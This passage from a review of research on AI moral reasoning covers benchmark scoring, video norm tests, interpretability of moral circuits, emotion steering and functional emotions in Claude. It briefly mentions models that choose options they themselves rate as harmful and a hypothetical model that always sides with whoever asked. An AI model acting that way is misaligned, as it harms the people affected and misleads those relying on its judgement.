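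A researcher could find out how much of the overlap is generic by comparing the list a model wrote for one dilemma with the human criteria for another. If a list written for a dilemma about a dog in a dormitory included most of the criteria for one about the climate, a high overlap would be weak evidence that the model had understood either dilemma.

Differences between the human and model lists of criteria suggest that models rely more on general advice. In one dilemma, a music journalist named Alex must decide whether to write about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. Only the philosopher's criteria included the points that the other members might be blameless and that another journalist could write the article if Alex refused. Only GPT-5.4's included the points that Alex's lifelong devotion to the band might be a source of bias and that Alex could consult an editor.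 Across 100 dilemmas, points found only in human lists most often concerned consequences, while those found only in model lists most often concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion.

A model can write that last criterion without doing what it requires. "A good answer weighs the dog's welfare against the student's distress" is a sensible criterion, but it doesn't specify which matters more. Two people could list the same considerations and reach opposite conclusions, one after careful thought and the other by always siding with whoever asked. So the lists are fairly good evidence that a model can name relevant considerations, but weak evidence that it can weigh them. Kilov and colleagues' task of dividing 100 points among the features comes closer to testing that. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing criteria and giving an analysis are different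 tasks, and that their method can't check whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning. They still think the scores on the rewritten criteria show that models can weigh considerations, but this is true only if those criteria remained demanding enough.

### How the answer format affects the score

Zhu and Lazar are on firmer ground when they argue that a poor score can come from how researchers ask. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from encyclopedia articles about three moral theories. They gave a model the premises of an argument and asked for the conclusion, or gave it the conclusion and asked for the premises. An automated judge compared the answers with a key, and the researchers calculated

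F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The researchers read the intermediate reasoning of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, and found that it had tried to do the task but often lost points over format. Models tended to offer several conclusions when the answer key contained only one. If one of four conclusions is right, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. Models also split a compound claim into two correct halves, and the judge sometimes accepted neither half.

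In a follow-up with five models, telling them how many premises to give raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With its best format, each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 overall. Choosing each model's best format after seeing the results inflates the scores, and giving the number of premises reveals part of the answer. When the researchers used one improved format for every model, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58.

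Even the higher scores may depend heavily on memory. Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, presumably because the models had already learned these standard arguments. The judge also agreed only moderately with a human marker, and no people took the test for comparison.

Kierans and colleagues penalise the long lists that Zhu and Lazar's measure rewards. Neither approach suits every task. An argument has a definite conclusion, so extra guesses deserve a penalty. But a dilemma has more relevant considerations than any philosopher will write down, so a model shouldn't lose points for finding one that the philosopher missed.

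### From written cases to video

The writer of a vignette has to decide what to mention. A reader told that "a child is standing behind the lawnmower" doesn't have to notice the child, as someone looking at the garden would. Only five of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed used anything other than text.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on first-person videos of everyday activities. For each video, the model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and then the best of five justifications. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping at once conflicts with staying safe, so the most appropriate action is to get to dry ground first. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right in 53.7 per cent of the 1,853 questions, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. Always picking the same option would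 have scored 25.3 per cent. In a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to mistakes in reasoning about norms and under a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

These models are now old. Two people also screened the questions, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This screening helps explain why other people agreed with the answer key so often. The justifications added little to the test. Gemini chose the right action 58.9 per cent of the time, and in about nine out of ten of those cases it also chose the right justification. Each action came with its own justification, so a model that had chosen an action mainly had to find the matching reason.

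Other studies find that models have difficulty with pictures. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), every model reasoned better about norms in text than in images. *MM-SCALE* (2026) warns that explanations need careful interpretation, because a model may describe an image correctly and still base its moral judgement only on the accompanying description of the action.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, object to giving models a list of actions to choose from, because in real life people have to think of the options themselves. People who reviewed the earlier video test for them often disagreed with its answers, mainly because the action marked as best neglected immediate safety. Their own benchmark has 190 clips annotated by people and 1,230 annotated by a language model. A model has to propose reasonable next actions, give a reason for each, and link each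 reason to something visible in the scene. For example, it might propose switching off a mower because care is needed, and link that reason to a child visible in the clip.

Two people who annotated the same 20 clips agreed well about the facts, reasons and possible actions (0.81 or more on the researchers' measure of agreement), but less about which action to choose (0.61). Scoring only the choice would therefore penalise models for disagreements that careful people also have.

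The total score, R, combines how well a model's actions (A), facts (F) and supporting links (S) match the annotations, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

Because the scores are multiplied, a model that scores zero on one part cannot make up for it with the others. But when Li and colleagues took perfect answers and replaced the reasons with wrong ones, R fell only to 0.83. If the actions and facts still scored 1, S must have been about 0.57, since 0.57^(1/3) ≈ 0.83. The links kept that much credit because S also rewards matching facts and broad categories of norm, and the cube root then reduced the effect on R. Checking whether a model does the right thing for the right reason therefore requires looking at S separately. The twelve models that Li and colleagues tested often found plausible actions and relevant facts but struggled to connect them properly.

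Video still gives a model some of the help that a written vignette does. Someone has cut the recording around the moment of decision, which is a clue that something there requires a choice. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer long, uncut recordings, in which a model would first have to detect that a moral question had arisen.

They also point out that none of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated reasons were the ones behind its verdict. Changing the case would help check this too. If the stated deciding factor in a model's advice against taking the German shepherd is the size of the room, the advice should change when the student has a house with a large garden.

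## Evidence from inside AI models, and whether a moral judge needs emotions

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict, so researchers also study how it calculates the verdict. With openly available models, they can record and change every intermediate result.

### Finding a component and testing what it does

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Components called attention heads pass information from earlier words to later ones, and most models have hundreds of them.

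A researcher can train a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a sentence is about theft. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to interfere with the calculation and watch the verdict. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Copying:** take a component's output for one sentence and put it into the calculation for another.
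- **Removing:** replace the component's output with its average, so that it no longer depends on the sentence.
- **Steering:** add a pattern of activations that represents something, such as anger, to amplify it.

### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* applies these methods to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers used pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same sentence with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". They scored each sentence by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to 14 approving next words, such as "right" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones.

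Suppose a model scores +0.5 on a sentence about comforting and −0.5 on one about mocking. The researchers run the mocking sentence again, but give one attention head the output it produced for the comforting sentence. If the score rises to −0.45, the head has an effect of 0.05 on this pair. They repeat this for every head.

A head with a large effect might respond to moral content, but it might also respond to any judgement of conduct, or only to the word "morally". The researchers therefore added several controls:

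- pairs of the same form about other norms, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party, and inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip;
- pairs in which nobody's conduct is at issue, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought;
- a version of every sentence without "morally".

Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed with those categories. They had already used other sentences to choose the ten most promising heads in each model. Testing the heads on those same sentences would have made them look more specialised than they are.

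Raw effects are also misleading, because almost every head had larger effects on moral sentences than on the original neutral ones. The researchers therefore compared shares:

share of a head = size of its effect ÷ total size of all heads' effects

A head with an effect of 0.02 on one pair, out of a total of 0.2, has a share of 10 per cent. If its effect on another pair is 0.05 out of 0.5, its share is still 10 per cent, although the raw effect is 2.5 times as large.

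| The ten heads in each model | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs ÷ share on pairs about other norms (97.5% interval) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Preference for the better act lost when the heads are removed, moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| The same, pairs about other norms | 28% | 21% |

The heads contribute as much to judging a rude guest or a careless camper as to judging cruelty. They also aren't specific to norms. When the word "morally" was left out, they contributed the same share on pairs such as winning and losing a village raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody does anything right or wrong.

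The researchers also examined features, which are patterns that a second program learns in order to describe a model's activations. The features that had seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally". They were 70 to 99 per cent as active on phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases. Their activity fell to a third or less on moral phrases without the word.

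Yet the models could tell moral matters from others. In 81 to 92 per cent of cases, they gave the category chosen by the raters the highest probability as a completion of "is a matter of", compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among the five categories. This knowledge had a small influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the pattern that carried it weakened the preference for the better moral act by 2 to 11 per cent, and weakened other preferences less or not at all.

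A classifier could also identify the category from the output of the ten heads, with a typical accuracy of 83 per cent. But it did equally well with ten heads chosen at random, which shows why finding information in a component is weak evidence about what the component does.

The researchers conclude that the models use largely the same mechanisms to judge a theft, a risky shortcut and a rude remark. This need not be a defect. Some psychologists think that people's moral judgement is also one use of a general capacity for evaluation, and a person who judges theft and rudeness with the same parts of the brain may still distinguish one from the other.

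The method may also make judgements look more alike than they are. The approving words include "acceptable", "justified", "right" and "good", so one score combines permissibility, justification, wrongness and plain evaluation. A component that distinguished blame from permissibility would be hard to find this way. The researchers also did not test whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, which is the central question of the moral/conventional task. Removing the ten heads reduced the preference by only about a fifth to a quarter, so much of the verdict must depend on other parts of the model.

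The results for choices were less clear. When the models had to pick one of two acts, labelled A and B, only about half of them were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. Judging an act and choosing it may therefore depend on partly different components, which might help explain why models sometimes choose an option they rate as harmful.

### Which neurons are most active in one small model

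In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded one model's internal activity without interfering with it. They gave the model 54 prompts, including trolley problems, policy questions and role-playing scenarios. For each prompt, a program listed the most active neurons (small units within the model's layers), along with another AI system's descriptions of what each neuron usually responds to.

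About 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, whatever the kind of prompt. The highest-ranked of these typically came third on the list for trolley problems and ninth for the other prompts. For a question about Kohlberg's theory, it came 33rd, although the question contained plenty of moral vocabulary. That question asked for a ranking or percentages, and groups of neurons described as mathematical were prominent.

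Dasdan and colleagues hypothesise that the wording and setting of a prompt determine which family of neurons leads, and that the model then forms its answer within that frame. They call this frame-conditioned moral computation. If they are right, a model might judge the same dilemma differently when it is described in medical rather than legal language. To test this, researchers would have to change the wording without changing the moral facts, then copy or remove the leading neurons and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

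These results are fragile. When the researchers relabelled a single neuron as unrelated to ethics, the typical position of the first ethical neuron in trolley problems fell from third to sixth or seventh. They collected no non-moral prompts for comparison and kept only one answer per prompt. Of the 31 answers to trolley problems, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 made no clear recommendation.

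Some broad features of the calculation may be common across models, because the study of 14 models, which included the same small Llama model, found similar heads involved in all of them. Neurons seem to vary more. Removing the neurons that best separated moral from other norms specifically weakened moral verdicts in four models, all of them Llamas. A pattern among the neurons of one Llama is therefore a reason to examine other models, but it provides little evidence about larger ones.

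### Steering a model towards anger

In human experiments, anger left over from one situation made people more punitive towards unrelated wrongdoers. *Sparks of Rationality* describes two ways to induce an emotion in a model before testing it for such an effect. Researchers can tell the model to simulate the emotion, or they can add a pattern of activations that represents the emotion.

A model told to show fear tends to reason calmly about what a frightened person would do, while a model steered towards fear writes in a frightened tone. The researchers call the first "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking". Instructions often had extreme effects. For example, a Qwen model told to be mildly afraid never gambled, whereas the same model steered towards fear became more cautious but still responded to how much it could win.

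The models judged how much to blame people such as Dave, who sells a used car without mentioning a defect that later costs the buyer $1,000. Steering the models towards anger tended to raise their ratings of blame and punishment, but less reliably when extended reasoning was switched off.

One explanation is that steering mainly changes the reasoning, which then changes the answer. When the researchers steered one model only while it reasoned, not while it gave its final answer, its choices in several tasks shifted about as much as when they steered the whole response. These choices were about money, so the explanation is less certain for judgments of blame.

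It is also unclear how closely the added pattern corresponds to anger. Angry people recommend less help for welfare recipients, but models steered towards anger often recommended more. The researchers suspect the pattern mixes anger with moral outrage or compassion.

Steering models towards disgust made them condemn wrongdoing more severely, but disgust has little or no reliable effect on people's moral judgements. The models' judgements are closer to the results of early published experiments than to how people actually judge. They may have learned from their training text how disgust is supposed to affect moral judgement. The researchers offer a similar explanation for the consistent effects of emotion in a well-known bargaining game.

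### Functional emotions in Claude

To steer a model, researchers must first find a pattern that represents the emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with each emotion.
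2. They recorded the model's activations for the stories and averaged them separately for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across emotions, leaving what was distinctive about, for example, guilt. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

This produced an "emotion vector" for each emotion. The vectors responded to meaning as well as words. For example, the "guilty" vector was active when a user had gone to a party instead of ringing his mother on her birthday. Activity along the emotion vectors also changed when the researchers edited a message about taking a painkiller, changing only the amount from a safe dose to a dangerous one.

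The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity 212 points above the alternative about 77 per cent of the time, and one 303 points below about 15 per cent of the time.

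Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion causes the model to express itself and behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They do not claim that the model feels anything. They found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to an emotional state of Claude's own, although the model could keep track of one by looking back at earlier words. They also note that the same method could find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which few people would take as evidence that Claude was hungry or sore.

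Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions influence the performance. Chris Olah, a co-author, later went further in public, describing internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he said he didn't know what this meant. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) objects that "functional" is too loosely defined, and asks what it would take for these states to serve the purposes that emotions serve in people.

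Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that the experiments do not adequately distinguish valence, the quality that makes an emotion pleasant or unpleasant, from preferences, value judgements, beliefs about other people's feelings, or role-play. For example, Claude's low score for defrauding the elderly might mean that the model finds the prospect unpleasant, or only that it judges fraud to be wrong. In that second case, an experiment on emotion would partly be measuring moral judgement.

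Williams also discusses a study by Ren and colleagues, who tested 56 models for "functional pleasure and pain". They inserted pairs of conversations into a model's memory as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. The answers were fairly consistent, especially in larger models. But they correlated only moderately (0.47 on average) with the models' ratings of how happy each conversation had made them, and a model could produce both the comparisons and the ratings by working out how a person would have felt. Ren and colleagues take no position on whether the models have conscious experience.

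### Having, representing and expressing an emotion

A novelist can represent a character's guilt without feeling guilty, and a receptionist can express regret in a warm apology without feeling any. Representing an emotion, expressing it and having it are therefore distinct, and tests on AI models differ in which of these they detect.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
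| Judging the tone of an answer | The model expresses anger | Whether it represents anger internally |
| Asking the model how it feels | The model reports anger | Whether it describes a state of its own, plays a role or imitates people |
| Reading its activations | The model represents anger | Whose anger it represents, and whether it uses the representation |
| Adding an anger vector | The representation can change the answer | Whether the model's judgements normally depend on it |
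| Removing an anger vector | The model's judgements normally depend on the representation | Whether the model itself is angry |

In a moral case, it matters whose anger a model represents. A model that reads a complaint about a colleague who steals credit may represent the writer's anger in order to reply well. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion vectors for itself, for users and for characters in stories, and they found no separate set for its own emotions.

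None of these tests by itself shows that a model has an emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes that evidence of a system's own emotions would have to track its own history and circumstances, rather than reflect the emotional concepts in human text. Suppose a model wrongly accuses someone. If it had something like guilt, that state should arise because the model made the accusation, not when it reads about someone else making one. It should also persist when the conversation changes topic and make the model more inclined to repair the harm. A model that met all these conditions might still feel nothing, because they describe only how guilt functions.

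### Would a judge without feelings really judge?

Malle and Scheutz expect people to accept an artificial judge without emotions if it responds to severity, causality and intention, and matches the intensity of its words to the gravity of the wrong. A sentimentalist could agree and still say that the machine only imitates moral judgement. The sentimentalist's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To judge an act wrong is to disapprove of it, and not just to know that other people do.
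2. To disapprove of an act is to feel something about it, or to have a lasting disposition to feel something.
3. The machine has neither the feeling nor the disposition.
4. So the machine does not really judge the act wrong.

The first premise has some force against language models because they, like Levy's anthropologist, might apply moral rules without accepting them. A critic can reply that a moral judgement is just a belief that an act violated a norm, which a machine could have without disapproving of anything, but the critic must still explain what distinguishes a judge who accepts the norm from one who only reports it.

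One possible difference is that the judge who holds a norm also follows it. This bears on the second premise, because disapproval may not require feeling. A judge might disapprove of cruelty if it refuses to take part, objects when others are cruel and gives weight to the victim's interests in its own decisions. This would extend Malle and Scheutz's reply about empathy, that an agent can attend to others' pain without sharing it.

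The sentimentalist can answer that a spam filter reliably rejects advertisements without disapproving of them. But a spam filter can't give reasons for its decisions, or reverse one on learning that the sender had a good excuse. A machine that did both, and acted accordingly, would be much harder to dismiss as a moral judge. The models that recognised a harm and chose it anyway would not meet this standard, whether or not a moral judge needs emotions.

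Functional emotions are at present weak evidence against the third premise. They show that a model can represent indignation and that such representations can affect its behaviour, but a sentimentalist requires the indignation to be the model's own. Sentimentalists who require conscious feeling would not accept a functional state even if it were the model's own. Those who require only a disposition that plays the right part in judgement and conduct have more reason to follow this research.

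Removing emotion vectors would be a more informative experiment than adding them. When adding an anger vector raises a model's ratings of blame, it may only be biasing a judgement that the model could make without it, as leftover anger does in people. If researchers removed the vectors for anger, guilt and disgust and the model still distinguished accidents from deliberate harms, its judgements would not depend on those representations. Malle and Scheutz would expect this result. A sentimentalist could accept it too, and say that the model had never been making moral judgements. The experiment could therefore show how the model reaches its verdicts, but not whether they are moral judgements.

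A bad feeling may also be what makes people notice that there is something to judge, a use of emotion that Malle and Scheutz's condition leaves out. A judge can respond to severity, causality and intention only after noticing the case. A machine without emotions would need another way to notice cases, and vignettes can't test whether it has one, because the experimenter has already pointed the case out.

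A system can convey the gravity of hitting a child by saying firmly that it was a serious wrong, without claiming to be appalled when nobody has shown that it has such feelings. Some listeners, particularly the child's parents, may still find this cold.
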